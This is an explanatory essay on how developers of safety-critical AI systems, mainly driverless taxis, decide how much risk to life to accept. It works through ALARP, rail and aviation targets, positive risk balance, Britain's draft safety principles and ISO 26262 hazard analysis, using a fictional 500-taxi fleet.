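# How developers of safety-critical AI systems decide when lives are at risk and the risk is uncertain

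## The decisions developers face and the terms they use

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Railway signals, autopilots, pacemakers and radiotherapy machines are old examples. Driverless cars and software that reads medical scans are newer, and part of their behaviour comes from training on data instead of from engineers' instructions.

The team that built a safety-critical AI system has to decide whether to release it, release it under restrictions, or hold it back. Any of these choices can lead to deaths. Delaying a driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers means that some people die whom the car would have saved, though nobody can identify them, while releasing one that crashes more often kills people who would otherwise have lived. The team does not know which kind of car it has built, because fatal crashes are so rare per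 mile that little short of large-scale use would reveal the difference.

### A fleet of 500 taxis

A fictional company has 500 driverless taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 25 million miles. On American roads, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers covering the same distance as the fleet would cause about 0.3 deaths a year, or roughly one every three years and four months.

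The rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is rounded and slightly out of date. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate is usually higher in the second half of the year. At the 2025 rate, the expected number of deaths for human drivers over the fleet's 25 million miles would be 0.28 instead of 0.3. The choice of state matters much more than the rounding. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, which is equivalent to 0.12 to 0.40 deaths over the same distance.

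The company has to make roughly these decisions, in roughly this order:

1. How much risk to life to accept, and by what rule. One candidate is ALARP, the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable".
2. What could go wrong with the taxis, and which design measures to take against it.
3. How much test evidence is enough.
4. How to choose when nobody can put a trustworthy probability on the outcomes.
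5. Whether the safety case, a structured argument that the taxis are acceptably safe, survives a serious attempt to break it.
6. Whether to release, with how many cars, where and under what limits.
7. What to watch once the taxis carry passengers, and what result should take them off the road.

Individual engineers must also decide what to do when they think the company has got one of these decisions wrong. Makers of everyday software and of general-purpose AI, such as large language models, face versions of the same decisions.

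In practice, developers don't always make these decisions in the numbered order. They cannot foresee every situation on a public road, so some of their design assumptions will turn out to be false. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that when field evidence shows developers underestimated a risk, they must re-evaluate it, and in severe cases ground the fleet until they have fixed the problem.

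### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A taxi that sometimes fails to brake for objects ahead has a hazard even on an empty road, where the failure causes no harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) splits the likelihood into three parts: how often the hazardous behaviour occurs, how much of the time the vehicle is somewhere the behaviour could hurt someone, and how often someone or something brings the situation under control.

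The parts multiply, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose a taxi fails to brake for an object once every 10,000 miles, which makes 2,500 failures a year across the fleet. If the object is a pedestrian in one case in 500, a taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian five times a year. If the pedestrian jumps clear or a back-up brake engages nine times out of ten, the fleet hits one person every two years. If one such collision in ten is fatal, the hazard causes 0.05 deaths a year, a sixth of the total for human drivers.

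The engineers can work on each of these factors: they can improve the software, keep the taxis away from streets full of pedestrians, or fit a better back-up brake. If the better brake halves the collisions, the remaining 0.025 deaths a year are the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all protective measures.

That number covers only one hazard, and twelve hazards of the same size would bring the fleet to 0.3 deaths, the same as human drivers. Carmakers usually examine each hazard separately and treat the car as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, does not explicitly require developers to calculate the net risk of the whole vehicle. UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, highly recommends adding the risks up.

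The engineers could not bring residual risk down to zero by making the taxis extremely timid. A taxi that stops whenever it is unsure still carries some risk, and it gives up much of its use as transport, as Nolte, Brettin and colleagues observe. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that interfered with emergency crews. Such interference often involves a car immobilising itself because it cannot handle a situation safely. The city's responders reported at least 55 incidents, a count the fire department later raised to 74. None definitively led to injury, but a car stopped in front of a fire engine endangers the people waiting for help.

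The operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in the standards) is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to work. For the example fleet, it might be one city's streets below 45 miles an hour, without snow. In older systems, a human usually enforced the boundary. For example, a pilot is supposed to avoid weather the aircraft cannot handle. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so, as Koopman and Widen point out, the vehicle itself must not start a trip when conditions are outside its domain, and must respond acceptably if unexpected snow puts it outside the domain during a trip.

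### Chance, ignorance and two ways to fail

Even if the company knew that its taxis were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, it could not predict the number of deaths next year. If fatal crashes are independent rare events, a fleet that averages 0.3 deaths a year has a 74% chance of a year with none. The spread of possible results around a known average is called chance variation, and further study cannot remove it.

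The company's main problem is that it does not know the average number of deaths a year. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce. But chance variation makes useful evidence slow to gather. If the taxis were twice as dangerous as human drivers, with an average of 0.6 deaths a year, the chance of a death-free first year would still be 55%. A death-free year is likely in either case, so the company would learn very little from one about how dangerous its taxis are. Some uncertainty will also remain however much evidence the company gathers. Nolte and colleagues hold that there is always some uncertainty about what a system will encounter in the open world.

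The type of failure also matters, because only some types are easy to count. A random failure happens when a working part breaks, such as when a chip burns out or a connector corrodes. Engineers can measure how often such parts fail, and adding a second computer helps a great deal because two computers seldom break at the same time. A design fault is a mistake or gap in the specification, the code or the training. It is in every copy of the system from the start, and when a situation triggers it, every copy is liable to fail in the same way, so a second computer running the same software gives little protection.

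Koopman and Widen give the example of a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its software tracked only the front half, and the taxi drove into the back half. No part had worn out, so any other car running that software behind such a bus was presumably exposed to the same crash.

ISO 26262 defines hazards as arising only from malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour the designers did not intend. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cars that work as specified but are still dangerous, because the specification left something out or the sensors and software were not good enough for the road.

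### Why a learned component is different

In classical safety engineering, engineers first specify what the system must do, then break that down into requirements for each part and then for each unit of code. Afterwards they test every level against its requirements. This is called the V model because diagrams show specification going down one side of a V and testing going up the other. The model depends on complete requirements, because testers can only check a part against requirements that have been written down, and auditors can only trace written requirements back to the hazards they guard against.

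A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. To make a pedestrian detector, developers collect a very large set of labelled street scenes and adjust a neural network's parameters until its answers match the labels. These scenes replace a specification, but no collection of them is complete. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, conclude that such a component violates an assumption built into the standard. They also ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. "An upright figure on two legs" leaves out wheelchair users, and almost any revised definition would also leave people out. Rules can only partly define human categories like this one, so developers also need examples.

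Perception is hard to specify, so telling developers to write the specification first does not help. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives this difficulty as the reason engineers turned to machine learning.

Good results on the training data are weak evidence that a network will perform well on new data, because training fits the network to the examples it was given. The most dangerous situations tend to be rare, so the training data often include few examples of them. The data also become outdated as streets change. Even a well-trained network makes some errors, and its developers can only estimate how many. Retraining it, even on the same data, can produce a network with a quite different internal structure, so a safety assessment of the old version may not apply to the new one.

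Partial specifications help somewhat. Salay and colleagues suggest checks such as a rule that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. Engineers can also trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, even if nobody can spell out what it means in pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) takes up the idea of a "perception contract". For each true state of the vehicle, the contract gives a set of outputs that includes whatever the learned component will report in some range of environments. Engineers can then use that set to analyse the vehicle without understanding the network. The guarantee applies only in environments where the contract holds, and the paper still starts from the 2017 complaint that learned components come without specifications.

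Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world breaks it as well, because nobody can list in advance every situation a car will meet, however its software is written. The problems they consider specific to AI are whether the training data suffice, the opacity of the network, and its tendency to change its answer sharply after a small change in the input. This distinction seems right, and a driverless taxi faces both kinds of problem. Its designers could not anticipate every situation even if they programmed it entirely by hand, and a learned pedestrian detector would lack a complete specification even on a closed test track where they had anticipated everything.

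### The standards and their legal force

The international standards body ISO states in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) that AI has too many uses and is changing too fast for anyone to set detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk. The document instead offers principles from which each project must build its own safety argument. It is one of seven documents that come up constantly in this field.

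| Standard | What it covers | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry | 2nd, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in cars | 2nd, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Cars that are dangerous although nothing has malfunctioned | 1st, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | 1st, 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | 3rd, 2023 |
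| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Revision C, 2011 |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for medical devices | 3rd, 2019 |

ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, and both use integrity levels, grades that set how rigorously engineers must build and check a safety function. Several of these editions will soon be replaced. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put the new ISO 26262 in 2027 at the earliest. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. It reviewed the medical standard in 2025 and left it unchanged.

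None of the seven is a law. Companies adopt them voluntarily, or because customers and regulators expect it. That expectation is strong in aviation because the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only one, to show that aircraft software meets its binding rules. IEC 61508 is less closely tied to the law. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that it is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not by itself create a legal presumption that a product complies.

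Different binding rules apply to driverless cars. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell an automated vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers those that need no driver within their operating domain. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify, which means they declare that their own vehicles meet the federal standards. These standards consist mostly of tests for conventional safety features. NHTSA can then investigate, and it can require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

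Voluntary standards can still acquire legal weight indirectly. Product laws typically require development in line with the "state of the art", which Nolte and colleagues explain can mean some combination of research, standards and industry practice. A carmaker that ignored ISO 26262 would break no law, but it might have to show that its alternative was as good. The binding regulations give limited guidance on how to show this. Both the UN and the EU regulation require vehicles to be free of "unreasonable" risk, but Nolte and colleagues reviewed both and found that neither defines risk or safety.

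## Setting how much risk to life is acceptable

The taxi company first decides how much risk to life it will accept, and by what rule. Some regulators make an operator keep paying for safety improvements until the next one would cost far more than its safety benefit is worth. Others compare a new system with the one it replaces, or cap the rate of failures or deaths. A fleet that meets one rule can fail another.

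### ALARP

ALARP comes from a case that reached the English Court of Appeal in 1949, a claim against the National Coal Board after a mine roadway gave way and killed a miner named Edwards. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by a British legal charity, an owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse the measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

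The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, stresses in *ALARP "at a glance"* that keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is different from balancing costs against benefits. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so it may have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth in money. In most cases operators make no explicit calculation, because HSE expects them to follow recognised good practice. A new technology may have little good practice to follow, and then the operator has to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles. HSE treats a measure as good practice only after evaluating it, so one competitor's decision to fit better equipment does not by itself oblige others to do the same.

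ALARP also has an upper limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes how the 1992 edition of a 1988 HSE document on nuclear power risks divided risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the upper limit at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The broadly acceptable region is below 1 in a million. A passenger who rides 5,000 miles a year in taxis as dangerous as human drivers would face a yearly risk of at most 1 in 17,000, which is in the middle region. The company could run the service, but it would have to look for further safety measures and justify each one it turned down.

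### Deciding whether to buy a sensor

Suppose a supplier offers the company an extra sensor for £3,000 a car, or £1.5 million for all 500 taxis. The engineers expect it to last five years and to prevent 0.06 deaths a year, which makes 0.3 deaths in total. At a round £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £0.6 million and the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the sensor. (ALARP is a British rule and the example fleet drives on American roads, but the arithmetic works anywhere.)

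Under ALARP, whether the company must buy the sensor depends on the disproportion factor, which is how many times the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. HSE has no formula for this factor, but it reports that its nuclear inspectors start from numbers submitted to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The company would have to buy the sensor at a factor of 3 but could refuse at a factor of 2.

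The £2 million is the value of preventing a fatality, not the price of any particular person's life. Economists derive this kind of value from what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The British value also includes lost output and medical costs.

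HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* still gives a value from 2003, £1,336,800. The government raises its value as incomes and prices grow, and the Department for Transport publishes an updated one with its road casualty statistics. As a rough guide, British GDP per head in cash terms has about doubled since 2003, and raising HSE's number in proportion gives about £2.7 million. The official number may well be different, which could matter here because, with a factor of 2, the sensor is required at any value above £2.5 million. The US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million, or about £10 million.

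| Value per death prevented | Benefit of the sensor | Cost divided by benefit | Required at a factor of 2? | Required at a factor of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1.34 million (HSE, 2003) | £0.40 million | 3.7 | No | No |
| £2 million (round number) | £0.60 million | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| £2.7 million (2003 value, roughly updated) | £0.81 million | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| £10 million (approximate US value) | £3.0 million | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

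At the American value the sensor passes even an ordinary cost-benefit test, with no disproportion factor at all.

Critics of the British value point out that it goes back to a 1997 survey of only 167 people. Philip Thomas, a British risk researcher, has argued that the answers do not support the official number, though economists who worked on the survey dispute his reading. More generally, people find tiny probabilities hard to think about, and often offer to pay about the same amount for a large reduction in risk as for a small one. Some critics also object to giving the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old the same value, while others would object to giving them different values.

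In this example, though, the least certain number is probably the 0.06 deaths prevented a year. If the true figure is 0.02, the cost is 7.5 times the benefit, and if it is 0.18, the benefit exceeds the cost. HSE warns in its checklist that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a cost only slightly over the limit is then not a compelling reason to refuse. If the limit is twice the benefit and the inputs are that uncertain, the cost would have to be about 6 times the benefit for the company to refuse the sensor with confidence, and it is 2.5 times.

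The calculation so far also leaves out injuries, which HSE wants included. In its table, HSE values a permanently incapacitating injury at about 15% of a death. If the sensor prevented one such injury over the five years, the benefit would rise to about £0.9 million and the ratio would fall to 1.7, so even a factor of 2 would require the sensor. Discounting matters much less, because HSE lets operators reduce future safety benefits by only up to 1.5% a year, which raises the ratio from 2.5 to 2.6.

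According to the checklist, a cost-benefit calculation cannot by itself show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and it cannot justify an intolerable risk or clearly poor engineering.

### Rail and aviation

The European railway standard EN 50126 lists ALARP as one possible acceptance rule and describes two others. One is the French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), under which a new rail system must carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. Because the rule applies to total risk, designers can let one hazard grow if they shrink another by more. GAMAB requires an existing system with a known safety record, and it becomes stricter over time as each new system becomes the comparison for the next.

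Under the German rule of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a new system must not add noticeably to the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries. This is the rate for children between about 5 and 15, assumed to be 2 in 10,000 a year. The usual cap on the added risk is a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year, because a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems at once.

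MEM gives odd results for driverless cars because it caps the risk to each person, which makes it lenient for a small fleet and strict for a large one. In a city of a million people, with the risk spread evenly, it would allow the 500 taxis to kill ten people a year, more than 30 times the 0.3 deaths expected from human drivers. But road crashes kill about 1 in 9,000 Americans each year, some eleven times the cap, so driverless cars that replaced every human driver would have to be that much safer.

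Aviation regulators set targets for failures instead of deaths. For large aircraft, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which American and European regulators interpret in their guidance as less than one in a billion flight hours. They based this number on an old accident record, in which serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and about a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems. Regulators therefore wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided that rate by 100 to set the limit for each failure.

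At an average of 20 miles an hour, the taxis drive 1.25 million hours a year. If they had 100 potentially fatal hazards and each met the aviation target, the fleet would have one fatal failure every eight years, compared with one death every three years and four months for human drivers. It is difficult to show that a hazard meets the target. Engineers can do this for hardware breakdowns but not for design faults. Under the aviation guidance, they do not have to put a probability on software errors, and instead follow the more rigorous development process in DO-178C. Developers of a pedestrian detector trained on street scenes cannot look up its failure rate or calculate it by adding up the failure rates of its parts.

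### Medical devices and unreasonable risk

ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each manufacturer writes its own criteria before it assesses the device, and then reduces the risks, first through the design itself and last through warnings. If a remaining risk still fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the manufacturer may use clinical data and published research to argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. It must then judge all the remaining risks together.

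This works fairly well for software that reads scans, because the same patient might suffer from a missed tumour or gain from an earlier diagnosis. It is harder to apply to a driverless taxi, because pedestrians who never use the service carry part of the risk.

Car standards and regulations require the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts would make it unacceptable in the context, which leaves the judgment almost entirely to whoever applies the definition. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that regulators in the United States consider how useful the product is, how many people it exposes, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. This test is close to ALARP in principle, but NHTSA applies it one defect at a time, usually through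 a recall after the cars are on the road.

A car can therefore pass without being safe overall. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, because young drivers crash more than older ones and currently make up only a small part of the traffic. Yet a regulator might find no specific defect that would justify a recall.

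### Safer than which driver?

Positive risk balance instead requires driverless cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers, which makes it close to GAMAB with human drivers as the existing system. It comes from the 2017 report of an ethics commission that the German transport ministry set up. Under the commission's second rule, licensing automated cars is unjustifiable unless they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. The third rule allows risks that technology cannot avoid, provided that the balance is positive. Koopman and Widen write that the German car industry has since treated positive risk balance as its main guide.

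For the example fleet, the rule seems to mean fewer than 0.3 deaths a year, though that figure is for average drivers in average cars on all kinds of road. Koopman and Widen report a fivefold difference in death rates between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. A taxi that keeps to slow city streets in good weather should have to be safer than people driving in the same conditions. The company must also decide whether to include drunk drivers in the comparison, which is a policy question that can't be answered with data.

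Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they ignore the age of the cars. Suppose human drivers would cause 0.3 deaths in average cars and 0.2 in the company's new cars, which have automatic emergency braking. If the computer driver causes 0.27 in the new cars, the company can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement over human drivers in average cars, although its software is 35% more dangerous than a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy" because the added risk from the software offsets part of the safety gained from the brakes.

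It is also unclear how much safer than human drivers driverless cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. For the fleet, the first level means about 0.06 to 0.075 deaths a year, and the second means one death in 333 years.

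### The British proposal

Britain is choosing a legal safety standard for driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a "statement of safety principles", which the transport secretary will use to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its public consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

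The consultation goes back to three possible standards from the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies. A driverless car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone the Commissions consulted agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The government chose the "careful and competent" standard, which the draft sets as a minimum.

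Some of the 80 respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent" driving. According to the Department for Transport's summary, they argued that this is not a high standard even for people, and that adopting it suggests the government accepts the current number of deaths. They also argued that matching a good driver is unambitious, because driverless cars have better sensors than people and don't get tired, and that the public may not forgive a machine for mistakes it would forgive in a person.

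The government replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or exhausted. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a higher one would be stricter than the UN's new regulation on automated driving, which also uses the "careful and competent" wording. It expects the stricter requirements to delay driverless cars, which might save lives.

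The point about definitions is the weakest of these, because it applies equally to the standard the government chose. The department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the responses either. Participants in its public workshops found the phrase ambiguous, and liked it more once they heard that it meant better than average.

The draft does not set a numerical safety target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department argues that early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one, and that collision statistics arrive too late to help with authorisation. Its ten principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and responding to the emergency services. The advantage is that examiners can test behaviour before release. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful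 drivers will make the roads safer, but this does not necessarily follow. For example, the robotaxi that drove into the back half of an articulated bus might have passed a long driving test that included no such buses.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government has not announced a final version. Industry groups broadly support the draft. The technology trade body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, calls the standard "genuinely demanding" but asks for more guidance on what it means. The law firm Stewarts wants firmer wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne argue that a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the overall standard. Parliament has to approve the final statement, and the department expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half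 of 2027.

### Why safer on average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars should reduce total harm, but they think a fleet could do so and still be unacceptable. One reason is that it might shift risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers would cause 0.3 deaths a year over the distance a driverless taxi fleet covers, including 0.05 pedestrian deaths, while the taxis would cause 0.15, including 0.10 pedestrian deaths. Across 100 such fleets, there would be 15 fewer deaths a year in total but 5 more pedestrian deaths. The taxis would meet the positive risk balance criterion, but Koopman and Widen would not accept them, because people who may never ride in a taxi would face more risk for the safety of those who do.

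Koopman and Widen also object to excusing negligent driving because the average safety record is good. Courts do not acquit a driver who runs a red light and kills someone just because the driver had 40 safe years before that. Saving 1,000 lives, they write, does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". They want manufacturers to meet the same standard of care as drivers. Counting only the crashes that are a robotaxi's fault can also hide danger. If robotaxis brake for no visible reason, other cars might run into the back of them twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, yet the other driver may be legally at fault every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want robotaxis to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer crashes overall than human drivers.

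The third problem is clusters of similar harm. Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car speeding through a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that almost nobody would call it a success, so people must care about something besides the total. Clusters are more likely with driverless cars than with human drivers, because every car in a fleet runs the same software.

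Crash totals can omit some patterns. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

Koopman proposes several minimum requirements and would have a self-driving car meet all of them. The car must be no worse than human drivers overall, must not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, must obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason to break them, and must have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall. He opposes combining these requirements into one weighted score, because a large enough gain for passengers could then offset added risk to pedestrians.

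The main reply is that every added requirement can delay a technology that would save lives. Kalra and Groves, researchers at RAND, argued in 2017 for releasing driverless cars once they are about 10% safer than human drivers. If all American cars were 10% safer, nearly 4,000 fewer people would die each year. But for the example company, a 10% improvement prevents 0.03 deaths a year, so holding back 500 taxis for a year to fix a danger to pedestrians does very little direct harm. Slowing the growth of the whole industry would do more harm, but that harm depends on whether early release makes later cars safer.

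The reply is strongest when a danger has no practical fix. If the 100 fleets could protect pedestrians by driving more slowly near crowds, requiring them to do so would probably save lives on both counts. If nothing would help, refusing to release the fleets would mean 15 more deaths a year, and someone would have to justify that refusal to the families of the people who died.

Koopman and Widen's position also has a practical weakness. They point out that early fleets drive too few miles to measure their overall death rate. The death rate for one group is even harder to measure. Human drivers covering the fleet's distance would cause 0.05 pedestrian deaths a year, or one every 20 years. So the company would have to check for shifted risk through injuries, near misses and behaviour that engineers can observe before anyone dies, such as failing to stop at crossings or running red lights.

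### Fairness between victims

The German commission's ninth rule, which covers crashes the car can no longer avoid, forbids choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also forbids setting one person's life against another's. The people who create the risk by travelling must not sacrifice bystanders to save themselves. However, the commission allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which leaves some tension within the rule.

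Koopman and Widen suggest a simple way to apply it. The car tries to avoid harming anyone, but once a collision looks likely, it must not steer towards a person who was not already in danger. For example, it must not swerve away from a tree if that means running over a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this may not minimise deaths. They also expect such dilemmas in only a small fraction of crashes, and say that a car that often ends up in them probably has more serious safety problems.

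Ordinary design choices probably affect far more people, such as how early the car slows near a school or how well its detector recognises wheelchair users. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more risk because of automated cars, even if total harm falls. Under the sixth principle in the British draft, which is slightly weaker, cars should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. In the earlier call for evidence, 85% of those who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The few who disagreed said that the UN rules already covered it, or that fairness has nothing to do with road safety.

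## Finding the hazards and designing against those that remain

Once the taxi company has decided how much risk to accept, its engineers have to find out what could go wrong. For example, a taxi might fail to brake in time for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, near an elementary school at drop-off time. Waymo reported that she had minor injuries. The company said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If that is right, the sensors, software and brakes all worked, so engineers who looked only for broken parts would not have found the hazard.

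### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers usually begin with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. Engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation and give each combination three scores. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, meaning how often the car is in that situation, runs from E0 to E4 (more than a tenth of driving time). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 (fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people involved could prevent the harm).

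The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. The standard gives the levels in a table, but if none of the scores is zero, adding the three digits gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is typically rated D, and losing the tail lights A. A higher level requires stricter design reviews, analysis and testing.

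For the pedestrian behind the van, severity is S3. Controllability is C3, because the taxi has no driver and the pedestrian has almost no time to react. Exposure depends on how the engineers describe the situation. City taxis spend far more than a tenth of their time driving past parked vehicles, which gives E4 and ASIL D. But someone is stepping out for much less than 1% of that time, which gives E2 and only ASIL B. Under ISO 26262, engineers must not lower the level by dividing situations too finely, but they still have to judge what counts as too fine.

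The scores also fit driverless cars poorly. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" when nobody is on board to take control. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues add in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020) that the number of situations to score may be vast, and that the car's own decisions change the scores. For example, a taxi that avoids school streets at drop-off time reduces its exposure.

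IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 derives, attaches failure rates to its four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Dangerous failures, function in constant use | Chance of failure when needed, function in rare use | Example fleet at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 12.5 a year |
| SIL 2 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1.25 a year |
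| SIL 3 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 8 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 80 years |

The rare-use figures are for functions such as an emergency shutdown valve, which a plant might need less than once a year. Pedestrian braking is in constant use, so the hourly rates apply. The last column multiplies them by the fleet's 1.25 million driving hours a year. At 20 mph, a taxi that fails to brake for an object once every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier example, fails about once every 500 hours, which is 200 times the maximum rate allowed even for SIL 1.

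The rates apply to random hardware failures. IEC 61508 prescribes development methods to guard against design faults, and these methods become stricter at each level. ISO 26262 has no official conversion between its levels and SILs, though engineers often treat ASIL D as roughly SIL 3.

### Looking for causes

To find out why a taxi might fail to brake, which an integrity level does not show, the engineers can draw a fault tree. They start from the accident and work backwards, joining possible causes by OR if any one would be enough, and by AND if all would have to happen together.

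Suppose a taxi's main brake controller and its back-up each fail 1 time in 100,000 when needed. Braking fails only if both fail, which would happen 1 time in 10 billion if the failures were independent. But if 1 in 20 of the main controller's failures has a cause that also disables the back-up, such as a fault in a shared power supply, braking fails 1 time in 2 million, 5,000 times as often. Fault trees are good at exposing such shared causes. They help less with the pedestrian detector, whose miss rate isn't on any supplier's data sheet. If it misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, it is 2,000 times as likely as the brakes to cause the accident.

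Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers take each part, list the ways it can fail and trace what would follow. They might find that a dirty camera lens delays detection by half a second. They usually consider one failure at a time, so they can overlook combinations of failures. They can also list only the failure modes they know about.

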